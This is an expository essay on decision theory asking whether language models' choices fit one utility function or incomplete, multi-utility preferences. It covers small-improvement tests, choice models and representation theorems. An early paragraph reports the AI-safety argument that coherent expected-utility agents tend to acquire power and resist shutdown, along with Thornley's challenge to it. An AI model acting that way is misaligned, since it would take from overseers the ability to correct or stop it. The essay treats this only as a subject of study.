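# Are the preferences of language models better modelled as incomplete than as a single utility?

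## Preferences, utilities and how a language model is asked to choose

A preference is a comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher, but need not think either is good. Economists and philosophers often describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Researchers now do the same for large language models. They repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, then look for numbers that fit its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes and concluded that a single utility function describes the larger models well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue instead that one model's answers come from several rankings. A model may also have no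 ranking for some pairs of outcomes, in which case its preferences are incomplete.

The answer matters for an old argument about advanced agents. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. Some writers on AI safety hold that any agent that cannot be represented this way will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They argue that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, and will therefore be expected-utility maximisers, which are likely to acquire power and resist shutdown. But no agent with incomplete preferences can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses such agents to challenge the argument.

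Whether preferences are complete also matters for training. Developers train language models using scores from a reward model, a network that learns from pairwise judgments how to score answers. A standard reward model gives each answer a single number. If the judgments came from several conflicting rankings, or included arbitrary picks between answers that the judge could not rank, those numbers misrepresent the judgments, and the language model is trained on misleading scores.

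### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

The basic notion is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y". An agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent between them (x ~ y) when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. Both conditions have critics, though they look innocuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example against each. It is not obvious that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. And a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed,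 B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity.

An ordinal utility function assigns a number u(x) to each option x so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. On a finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. To construct one from a complete and transitive relation, let each option's score be the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. For someone who prefers coffee to tea and is indifferent between tea and water, the scores are 3, 2 and 2. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x scores at least as high as y. If the preference is strict, x scores higher, because x counts towards its own score but not towards y's. Conversely, if x scores at least as high as y, then x ≽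 y, because otherwise, by completeness, y would be strictly preferred and would score higher. Any relation that matches a set of numbers in this way must also be complete and transitive, since of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

The counting method also produces numbers for an agent whose preferences have gaps. Where the agent has no ranking between two options, the method will wrongly place one above the other or treat them as equal. Having a utility score for every outcome is therefore no evidence that the agent's preferences are complete.

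The theorem's assumption of finitely many options matters, because a complete and transitive relation over infinitely many options may have no utility function. Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954 with a lexicographic ordering, the kind a dictionary uses. Experiments on language models use a list of perhaps 50 or 500 outcomes, so the problem does not arise there.

Ordinal utilities show only the order of preferences, so their averages are meaningless. If one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another has utilities 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average. Expected utility requires preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. It also requires two more axioms, independence and continuity, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added to completeness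 and transitivity. Both ordinal and expected utility functions require completeness.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose a travel agent offers Ana a week of walking in the mountains or a week of visiting museums in a large city, at the same price, and she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, which means she ranks the two holidays exactly equal. Or she may have a preferential gap, which means she doesn't rank them at all because they are so different.

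To find out whether the two holidays are tied or Ana has a gap in her preferences, the travel agent adds $20 in cash to the walking week. Ana would rather have the walking week with the $20 than without it. If she valued the two holidays equally, she must now prefer the walking week, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. If she still has no preference, she has a gap, though a large enough sum would presumably make her prefer the walking week.

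This is the small-improvement test, which descends from what the philosopher Ruth Chang called the small-improvement argument. According to Rabinowicz, she used it to show that two very different items can fail to be equal in value although neither is better. Thornley illustrates the contrast with an extra dollar bill, which decides the choice between two pots of ten dollar bills but may well not decide the choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

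The test assumes transitivity, so an agent who ignores small differences in value can fail it even if her preferences are complete. Suppose Ana prefers one holiday to another only when it is worth at least $15 more to her, and treats any smaller difference as a tie. A walking week is worth $100 to her and a city week $110, so she calls them equal. Adding $20 to the walking week makes it worth $120. She prefers this to the walking week alone, but still calls it equal to the city week. Her preferences are complete, but her indifference is not transitive. Philosophers have also objected that it may be vague which option is better in such cases, and that vagueness differs from the absence of a ranking. A failed small improvement is therefore good evidence against an exact tie in a transitive ranking, but it doesn't establish whether the cause is incompleteness, coarse discrimination or vagueness.

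A gap in someone's preferences also need not be permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some gaps exist only because the person hasn't reflected enough, and more thought would reveal a complete ranking that is already there. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others may never close, as perhaps when someone is asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

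### What a forced choice leaves open

A forced choice is a question that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. If Ana must name a holiday, she will name one, and she may do so by tossing a coin whether she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. Twenty answers for the mountains and twenty for the city therefore fit both states equally well. Defining preference as whatever the agent chooses would not help, because completeness would then hold automatically wherever the agent must choose. It would result from the question's format and provide no evidence about the agent.

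Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. The researchers infer that "always A" is the model's way of expressing indifference. They also found, over a wide range of models, that utility functions fit much better when such answers count as a 50–50 split. But a preferential gap would produce all of these results. Changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are easily large enough to give an agent with a gap a clear preference, and a gap would also be recorded as a 50–50 split. A smaller change, such as an offer of $3,020, would have been a better test of whether the model was indifferent or had a gap.

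One remedy is to allow more answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two options of a moral dilemma, which at least lets a model avoid choosing. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) cites experiments that let people declare two options incomparable, and a proposal to count a pair as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision.

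### From answers to frequencies

However, most of the data come from forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues present a model with two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the world, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They tell the model to answer with one letter. The outcomes range from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

A model may give different answers to the same prompt because it generates text by random sampling. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one token with probabilities that depend on the scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule has exactly the form of an economist's random-utility model. If the logits of "A" and "B" differ by d, the odds of "A" over "B"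 are e^(d/τ) to 1, where τ is a setting called temperature. Ignoring other tokens, a difference of 1 makes "A" the answer 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the answer with the higher logit approaches 100%. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, but for closed models they have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers.

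It would be a mistake to conclude that every language model has a utility function by construction. The logit belongs to the letter "A" in one particular prompt. Whether a holiday keeps the same score when its rival, its position or the wording changes is an empirical matter, and Buchanan and Foster accordingly test for it. (They also use "completeness" for something else, the probability that the model answers within the menu at all.)

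The order of the options affects a model's choice a good deal, so researchers ask each question in both orders. Suppose a model sees the two holidays ten times with the walking week first and picks it nine times, then ten times with the walking week second and picks it five times. The pooled choice frequency is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. A model that always answers "A" would pick the walking week all ten times when it comes first and never when it comes second, for a pooled frequency of 0.5. A model that picks it five times out of ten in each order would also have a frequency of 0.5. Pooling cancels the bias towards a letter, but it also hides the difference between these two models.

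Chawla and colleagues take more precautions. They compare 50 items in each of four domains, which makes 1,225 pairs per domain, and ask the model about each pair in both orders and in four wordings, some of which assign it a role such as professional comedian. They label the options with randomly drawn letters instead of a fixed "A" and "B". They discard any reply that matches neither letter and count the rest: if item i wins a_ij times against j and loses a_ji times, its choice frequency is a_ij / (a_ij + a_ji). Mazeika and colleagues have 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. They therefore start with a random selection and then favour pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose members have appeared in few comparisons. They run most prompts ten times at temperature 1.

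### Two formulas for a single utility

A single-utility model gives each option one score and lets choices follow the scores apart from noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the usual basis of reward models, the probability of choosing i over j is the logistic function of the difference between their scores θ:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the walking week has a score of 1.2 and the city week 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability of choosing the walking week is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), about 0.69. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Under this model, odds also multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 4 to 1, which can be tested against data.

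Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Here each option's utility is itself random: every time the question comes up, the score of x is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the higher draw wins. With independent draws,

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Keep the means at 1.2 and 0.4 and let the variances be 0.36 and 0.64. The denominator is then 1, and the probability is Φ(0.8), about 0.79. If the variances were 1.8 and 2.2 the denominator would be 2 and the probability Φ(0.4), about 0.66.

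Researchers fit either model by finding the scores that best match the observed frequencies. They usually check the result on comparisons held out from the fitting. All 28 fitted rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) passed a threshold of 85% accuracy on these comparisons. A looser approach drops the formula for the noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) requires only that choices agree with a single order at least half the time in its "weak utility model" and at least nine tenths of the time in its "high certainty model".

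Noise makes the small-improvement test harder to apply. Suppose two options have equal scores in a Bradley–Terry model, and adding $20 to one raises its score by 0.1. The probability of choosing that option then rises from 0.50 to about 0.525. Twenty answers are too few to detect this shift, because the observed frequency would have a standard error of about 0.11. Reducing the standard error to half the shift would take about 1,600 answers.

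### What "preference" means here, and the rivals to one utility

Here, a model's "preference" means a pattern in its choices. The term doesn't imply that the model feels drawn to anything or experiences anything. Chawla and colleagues likewise describe the model as behaving as if certain orderings had generated its answers, whatever the mechanism inside.

If preferences are patterns in choice, one forced choice can't show that a model's preferences are incomplete, because it always yields a choice. The pattern has to extend beyond one question, for example to what the model chooses after a small improvement to one option, or when it may decline to answer. Cailloux and Destercke say that a person prefers a to b only if the attraction towards a persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. This definition makes completeness testable, and people fail the test. In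 one experiment they describe, subjects compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the figure that would make the programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke concede that random wavering alone would be weak evidence of incompleteness, because a complete ranking plus noise can explain it. Systematic shifts like this one are harder to explain that way.

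Alternatives to the single-utility model drop different assumptions. An agent with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences, though they may still be transitive. A set of utility functions can represent such an agent. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a utility. If some functions rate the first option higher and others the second, the agent does not rank the pair, and a forced choice between them is arbitrary.

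In a mixture of orderings, each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random, and every ranking is complete and transitive. Ana might choose the mountains and the city equally often because half of her rankings put the mountains far ahead and the other half put the city far ahead. Adding $20 to one option would then hardly change how often she chooses each, so choice frequencies alone may not distinguish a mixture from a gap. They still differ, because a mixture has a ranking to answer from on each occasion, whereas an agent with a gap has no ranking of the two options.

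An agent with cyclic preferences violates transitivity, but may still have a definite preference in every pair. For example, it prefers the mountains to the city, the city to the beach, and the beach to the mountains. The car buyer whose attention moves from speed to safety to beauty can have the same kind of cycle. A mixture of transitive rankings can also produce this pattern. Suppose a third of the answers come from the ranking mountains, city, beach, a third from city, beach, mountains, and a third from beach, mountains, city. Then the mountains beat the city, the city beats the beach, and the beach beats the mountains, each two times in three, although none of the rankings contains a cycle.

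## Theorems that represent incomplete preferences by several utilities

### What completeness does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Besides completeness and transitivity, it assumes independence, which requires a ranking to survive when the agent mixes both lotteries with the same third lottery r in the same proportion:

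p ≽ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for any λ between 0 and 1.

The fourth axiom is continuity. In one common form, it requires that if lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, then p ≽ q. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that p ≽ q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q.

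The argument uses completeness when it assigns a utility to an option such as Ana's walking week. We offer her a gamble between the best holiday she can imagine and the worst, and look for the probability of the best at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the walking week. That probability is the utility of the walking week. But suppose she prefers the gamble when the probability is above 90%, prefers the walking week when it is below 60%, and has no ranking in between. Then no probability makes her indifferent, so this method can't give the walking week a utility. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, address the same problem with money. There may be no sure sum exactly as desirable as a gamble, so they use two sets, one of the sums that are at least as good as the gamble and one of the sums that the gamble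 is at least as good as.

Giving each option only a range of utilities, here 0.6 to 0.9 for the walking week, would lose information. The same week with an extra $20 might have a range of 0.62 to 0.91. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, yet Ana has no doubt that she prefers the week with the money. A set of whole utility functions keeps the missing information because it records which utilities for the two options belong to the same function.

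Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought that a theory that allowed for this would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they considered such a theory less satisfactory and did not develop it, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok recall in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002).

### One utility that respects every preference

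The first systematic attempt, by Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function and asked less of it. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the two must be equal. Nothing follows in the other direction. When p has the higher expected utility, the agent may prefer p or may have no ranking of the two. (Aumann had to repair one of his theorems two years later. His 1964 correction adds either a stronger continuity assumption or the condition that finitely many linear functions define the preferences.)

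Adding up a finite set of utilities that represents the agent's preferences gives such a function. If every utility function in the set assigns p at least as high a value as q, and at least one assigns p a higher value, then p has the larger sum. Maximising the sum therefore always leads to an undominated option, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. But as Dubra and colleagues point out, the preferences cannot be recovered from the sum. For outcomes that are certain, the counting method described earlier has the same limitation.

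One fitted score per outcome could therefore predict all the clear preferences of a language model whose preferences are incomplete. Evidence that a model's preferences are complete would have to come from the pairs where it has no clear preference.

### Any transitive relation fits some set of utilities

A multi-utility representation recovers the whole preference relation by keeping the utilities separate. In such a representation, x ≽ y exactly when every utility function assigns x at least as high a value as y.

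Ok's *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (2002) proved results of this kind for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok's *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011) found the requirements for such a representation "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. If the functions don't have to be continuous or have any other particular property, and there can be any number of them, the preferences only have to be transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself).

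The proof uses one function u_z for each option z, which equals 1 for every option at least as good as z and 0 for every other option. Suppose x ≽ y. If u_z(y) = 1, then y is at least as good as z, so by transitivity x is too, and u_z(x) = 1. Hence x scores at least as high as y on every function. Conversely, suppose x scores at least as high as y on every function. By reflexivity u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1, which means that x ≽ y.

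The converse is immediate, since "at least as high on every function" is a reflexive and transitive relation. So to claim only that some set of utilities represents an agent is to claim no more than that its preferences are transitive. Only intransitive preferences, which need other representations, could refute this claim. With 500 outcomes, the proof produces 500 functions with only two levels each, which hardly summarize the agent's preferences.

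A claim about the number of utilities is more informative. Suppose holidays may offer sun, good food and museums in any combination, and Ana considers one holiday at least as good as another only if it offers everything the other does. She has no ranking between sun alone and food with museums, so at least one utility must put sun alone higher. Likewise, at least one must put food alone above sun with museums. No single utility can do both, because adding a feature to a holiday never lowers its score. The first ranking would therefore put sun above food, and the second would put food above sun. The same argument applies to museums alone, so she needs at least three utilities. A claim that two utilities fit a set of preferences can therefore be false where the general theorem, which does not limit the number, still holds. A small set is also easier to work with in applications, so Munari (2020),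 in *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures*, looks for families that are both small and well behaved.

A set of utilities may instead describe gaps in what an observer knows about the agent's preferences, rather than gaps in the preferences themselves. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start from all the rankings compatible with a person's answers so far, and call a "necessarily preferred" to b when a is at least as good as b in all of them. In their example, we know only that someone prefers an option with grades (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one with (0, 4, 0), and that equal grades on a criterion don't affect a comparison. We can conclude that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but we can't tell how she ranks (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), though she may have a definite preference. An experiment that asks a language model about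 only some pairs of outcomes leaves the same kind of gap.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

Over lotteries there is more to test. The main theorem of Dubra and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2004, keeps independence and continuity and drops only completeness. Let X be a set of outcomes, either finite or a compact metric space (such as all sums of money from $0 to $100). A reflexive and transitive relation over the lotteries on X satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

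p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) gives a clear geometrical account of the proof for a finite case. By independence, the ranking of p and q depends only on the difference p − q. The differences that count as improvements form a closed convex cone, which is like an infinite wedge with its tip at zero. Scaling an improvement up or down, adding two together, or taking a limit gives another difference in the cone. Every closed convex cone is the intersection of a collection of half-spaces, and each half-space here corresponds to one utility function. If preferences are also complete, then for any difference, either it or its opposite is an improvement. The cone must then be a half-space, or the whole space if the agent is indifferent to everything, so one utility is enough.

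Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, once we allow the addition of constants. For example, we can replace a function u in U with 10u + 3, or add the average of two functions already in U, without changing the ranking of any two lotteries. When U contains a single function, this is the usual rule that an expected utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Each function in a larger set has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a difference of 1 on one function has no fixed equivalent on another. We also can't infer how many "values" an agent has from the number of functions in U, because we can keep adding averages indefinitely.

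Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, the corresponding theorem holds if the set of all outcomes is countable and fails if it is uncountable. This restriction does not affect a list of 500 outcomes. The model is still used for group decisions. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), each individual has several utilities and reserves judgment between two lotteries when those utilities conflict, and so does the planner who acts for the group.

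### An example with four options and a lottery

Suppose two utilities, u and v, represent Ana's preferences. Scenery counts most in u, and culture counts most in v. Her options are the walking week (W), the walking week plus $20 (W+), the city week (C), a week at the beach (B), and a lottery (L) that gives her W or C on the toss of a fair coin. W has a utility of 8 on u and 2 on v, while C has 2 on u and 8 on v. The expected utility of L is therefore (8 + 2)/2 = 5 on u and (2 + 8)/2 = 5 on v.

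| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: walking week | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| W+: walking week and $20 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| C: city week | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B: beach week | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| L: coin toss between W and C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Ana ranks two of the ten pairs. She prefers W+ to W and L to B. She has no ranking for W and C, W and B, W and L, W+ and C, W+ and B, W+ and L, C and B, or C and L.

She ranks W+ above W but ranks neither against C, which is the result the small-improvement test should give for a preferential gap. The representation also implies how large an improvement must be for her to prefer the walking week to the city week. If each $20 adds 1 to both utilities, adding $120 to the walking week makes the two weeks equal on v, and she then strictly prefers the walking week because it is much higher on u.

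The last column is a utility of Aumann's kind. It is consistent with both of her preferences, but it gives W, C and L equal values, although she is not indifferent between any two of them. The ties also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we had used 10u + v, which is equally consistent with her preferences, W would have scored 82 and C 28. With u + 10v, C would have scored far higher than W.

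### When beliefs are indeterminate too

So far Ana has known the probabilities. Often she will not, and then she may be unable to compare two options even though her tastes are complete. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) models this with one utility function and several probability distributions. One option is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution.

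Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 30% and 60%, and cares only about expected money. A friend offers her a bet that pays $10 if it rains and costs her $5 if it doesn't. At 30% she expects to lose 50 cents, and at 60% to gain $4, so she ranks neither betting nor not betting above the other. If she took the other side of the bet, she would expect to gain 50 cents at 30% and lose $4 at 60%, so she has no ranking there either. Someone with a single probability for rain would want one side or the other, unless that probability were exactly one third.

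*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) separates the two sources, calling them indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. If both are present, a natural representation is a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. This is harder to obtain than it looks, because averaging the expected utilities from two pairs may not give one that any single pair could produce. For example, say the chance of rain is 90% on one view, and the city week is worth 0.9 on a scale from the worst holiday (0) to the best (1), while on the other view both numbers are 0.1. Averaging the two views' expected utilities gives a 50% chance of rain, but the city week is now worth 0.82 if it rains and 0.18 if it stays dry, even though its worth didn't depend on the weather on either view.

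Nau shows that the usual axiom that tastes do not depend on the state of the world guarantees only that the representing set contains at least one proper pair. He has to strengthen this axiom to represent the preferences by proper pairs alone. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give two further axiom systems that cover incomplete beliefs and tastes together. People often assess probabilities and utilities separately, which gives them a set of each with every combination allowed, but Nau finds that this representation lacks a compelling basis in axioms.

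If an experiment asks a language model about a gamble without stating the probabilities, a failure to rank the options may come from the model's beliefs, its tastes or both. If the question states the probabilities and the model accepts them, the failure doesn't come from its beliefs.

### What an agent with gaps chooses

A complete ranking of finitely many options determines which one to choose, except for ties, but an incomplete ranking does not. If Ana is offered W, W+, C and B, she should not take W, because W+ is better. Her preferences don't determine which of the other three she should take, so we also need a choice rule.

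The most permissive rule allows any undominated option, so Ana may take W+, C or B. The options it allows depend heavily on what else is available. No sure option dominates B, but L, a coin toss between the other two holidays, does. Once L is available, the rule no longer allows B.

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, which is that the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. If Ana has booked the city week, she keeps it. If she has booked the walking week, she moves only to W+. Her final choice therefore depends on where she started, even though her preferences are the same in both cases. The permissive rule allows her to exchange W+ for C and then C for W, which leaves her with something worse than what she started with. Inertia prevents this.

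A forced choice between two hypothetical outcomes has no obvious status quo. If a language model treated the first option listed as the default, it would answer "A" in both orders whenever it had no ranking of the two. This is a third possible explanation of GPT-4o's answers about $3,000 and a car, besides indifference and arbitrary picking.

Under the remaining rule, the agent draws one of its utilities at random each time and maximises it. From the same four holidays, Ana takes W+ when she draws u and C when she draws v. She never takes B, although it is undominated. But in pairs she sometimes takes B over W+ (on v) and sometimes over C (on u). Menus of three or more options can therefore distinguish this rule from randomising over all undominated options, even when the two look alike in pairs. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic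 choice*, state the relevant condition. Suppose an agent randomises over all its undominated options, and x is an option on a menu. If the agent sometimes chooses x when it is paired with each of the options it sometimes chooses from the menu, then it must sometimes choose x from the menu too. Ana's choices under the random draw violate this condition when x is the beach week.

An agent could also fill every gap by the same rule, such as maximising u + v. Its choices would then match those of an agent with complete preferences, so nobody could detect the gaps from a record of them.

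### Telling indecision from indifference by choices

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that preferences inferred from choices can be incomplete. Economists had commonly held that such preferences must be complete, since people always choose something. When an agent strictly prefers neither x nor y, Eliaz and Ok call it indifferent if every third option that is better or worse than one is likewise better or worse than the other. Otherwise, the agent is indecisive. The small-improvement test is a special case in which the third option is an improved version of x.

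The difference appears in which consistency conditions choices satisfy. Standard theory assumes the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if an agent is ever willing to choose x when y is available, it must be willing to choose x from any menu that contains x and from which it is willing to choose y. Ana violates this axiom if she is willing to take any undominated option. When the menu is W and C, she is willing to take either. When W+ is added, she is still willing to take C, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take W too, but she isn't, because W+ is better.

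Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. It requires an option x on a menu to be an acceptable choice if, for every acceptable choice y from that menu, the agent is willing to choose x from some menu that contains y. Ana is never willing to choose W when W+ is on offer, so the weaker axiom does not require her to accept W here, and she satisfies it.

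Applying either axiom requires knowing everything an agent would be willing to choose from a menu, which a single choice does not reveal. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus. The items were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. One menu was then drawn at random for payment. Those who had selected everything on it received a random item from it, while the others chose again and lost some cash if they departed from their earlier selection. For 100 of the 138 people, removing at most 15 of the 50 decisions left choices that fitted a complete ranking, whereas simulated subjects who chose at random needed at least 25 removals. For 83% of those 100 people, the best-fitting ranking had at least one indifference. Gerasimou was testing for complete preferences, so he interpreted a multiple selection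 as indifference. The same design could be used to look for incomplete preferences by adding slightly improved versions of some items to the menus.

Two qualifications matter for language models. The criterion needs suitable third options. If Ana's list contained only W, C and B, she would have no strict preference among them, and the criterion would count her as indifferent between all three. Adding W+ shows that she is not indifferent between W and C. Ribeiro and Riella make a related point in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016). Eliaz and Ok admit only relations in which indifference matches their criterion, but this restriction does not narrow the range of choices the theory can explain. Choices alone therefore do not establish that two options with the same relations to everything else are really tied.

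The criterion also needs qualifying when choices are random. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply it to repeated choices by asking only whether an agent ever chooses an option, and they warn that this test is crude. If every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu, the choices count as consistent with indifference between all the options, even if the agent chooses one of them 99% of the time. A language model sampled at temperature 1 gives every answer letter some probability. An experimenter would therefore have to decide first how rare an answer must be to count as never chosen, and the result may depend on that threshold.

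### The best complete approximation

In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) define which complete rankings come closest to an agent's incomplete preferences. They measure closeness by comparing choices. For every possible menu, they count the options that are undominated under the preferences or the ranking but not both, then add up the counts. A best complete approximation is a complete ranking with the smallest total.

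Ana's preferences leave both options undominated in the menu of W and C and in the menu of W+ and C. Only W+ is undominated in the menu of W and W+, and both W+ and C are undominated when all three options are available. The ranking that ties W+ with C and puts W below them agrees with her preferences in every menu except that of W and C, where it allows only C, so its distance is 1. The ranking that ties C with W and puts W+ above them has a distance of 2, because it wrongly excludes C in two menus. Any ranking without ties that keeps W+ above W has a distance of 3. The first ranking is therefore the best approximation, but it represents Ana as indifferent between W+ and C and as strictly preferring C to W, neither of which is true of her.

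Nishimura and Ok prove that a best approximation always preserves the agent's strict preferences and indifferences, and only adds rankings between options the agent leaves unranked. The best approximation is sometimes simple. If Ana ranks holidays only by whether one offers every attraction another does, such as sun, food and museums, the best approximation ranks them by how many attractions they offer. If options have two grades on a finite grid, and one is at least as good as another only when both its grades are at least as high, the best approximation ranks them by the sum of their grades.

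A more familiar measure counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree. It treats all reversals alike, although some affect choice much more than others. With five options, swapping the top two changes the choice in eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it in only one. Nishimura and Ok suggest measuring how indecisive an agent is by the distance to the best approximation. But this distance is zero for an agent that can't rank any two of its options, because every option is then undominated in every menu, exactly as it would be for an agent indifferent between them all.

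## Theorems that represent intransitive preferences

The theorems so far keep transitivity, because a ranking that requires all the utilities to agree is always transitive. Transitivity can fail in two ways, which need different mathematics. An agent with intransitive indifference may treat A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, yet prefer A to C. An agent with a strict cycle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preferences quasi-transitive when strict preference is transitive, and acyclic when they contain no strict cycle. A strict cycle violates both conditions, but intransitive indifference is compatible with them.

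### Differences too small to notice

The usual example of intransitive indifference is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste one grain, so someone who dislikes sugar is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce modelled such cases in 1956 with a semiorder. It has one score u per option and a threshold ε, which he called the just noticeable difference:

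x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + ε.

Smaller differences count as ties. Ana's $15 threshold, in the earlier example, gave her preferences of this kind.

As her case showed, a semiorder can give the same result as a preferential gap in the small-improvement test. Let the threshold be 1, and let u(A) = 0, u(B) = 0.6 and u(A+) = 1.2. A+ is preferred to A, but B differs from each by only 0.6, so it ties with both.

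A second improvement can tell the two apart. If an option ties with both A and an improved version of A, it is within 1 of each, so the two versions differ by at most 2. Two noticeable steps would add up to more than 2, since each must exceed 1. *Partial representations of orderings*, by Estevan, Bosi and Zuanon, includes an equivalent condition in its definition of a semiorder: if x beats w and w beats z, any other option either loses to x or beats z. No semiorder allows the preferences in the example with two utilities, where Ana prefers the walking week with $40 to the same week with $20, and prefers that to the week alone, but can't rank any of the three against the city week.

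A common threshold also makes the range of cash adjustments that preserve a tie equally wide for every pair, provided a dollar always adds the same amount to the score. When preferences are incomplete, the range that leaves two options unranked can vary from pair to pair. On Ana's two utilities, where $20 adds 1 to both, the walking week stays unranked against the city week until someone adds or removes $120, a range of $240. It stays unranked against the beach week until someone adds $40 or removes $80, a range of $120. Against an identical walking week, any sum creates a preference.

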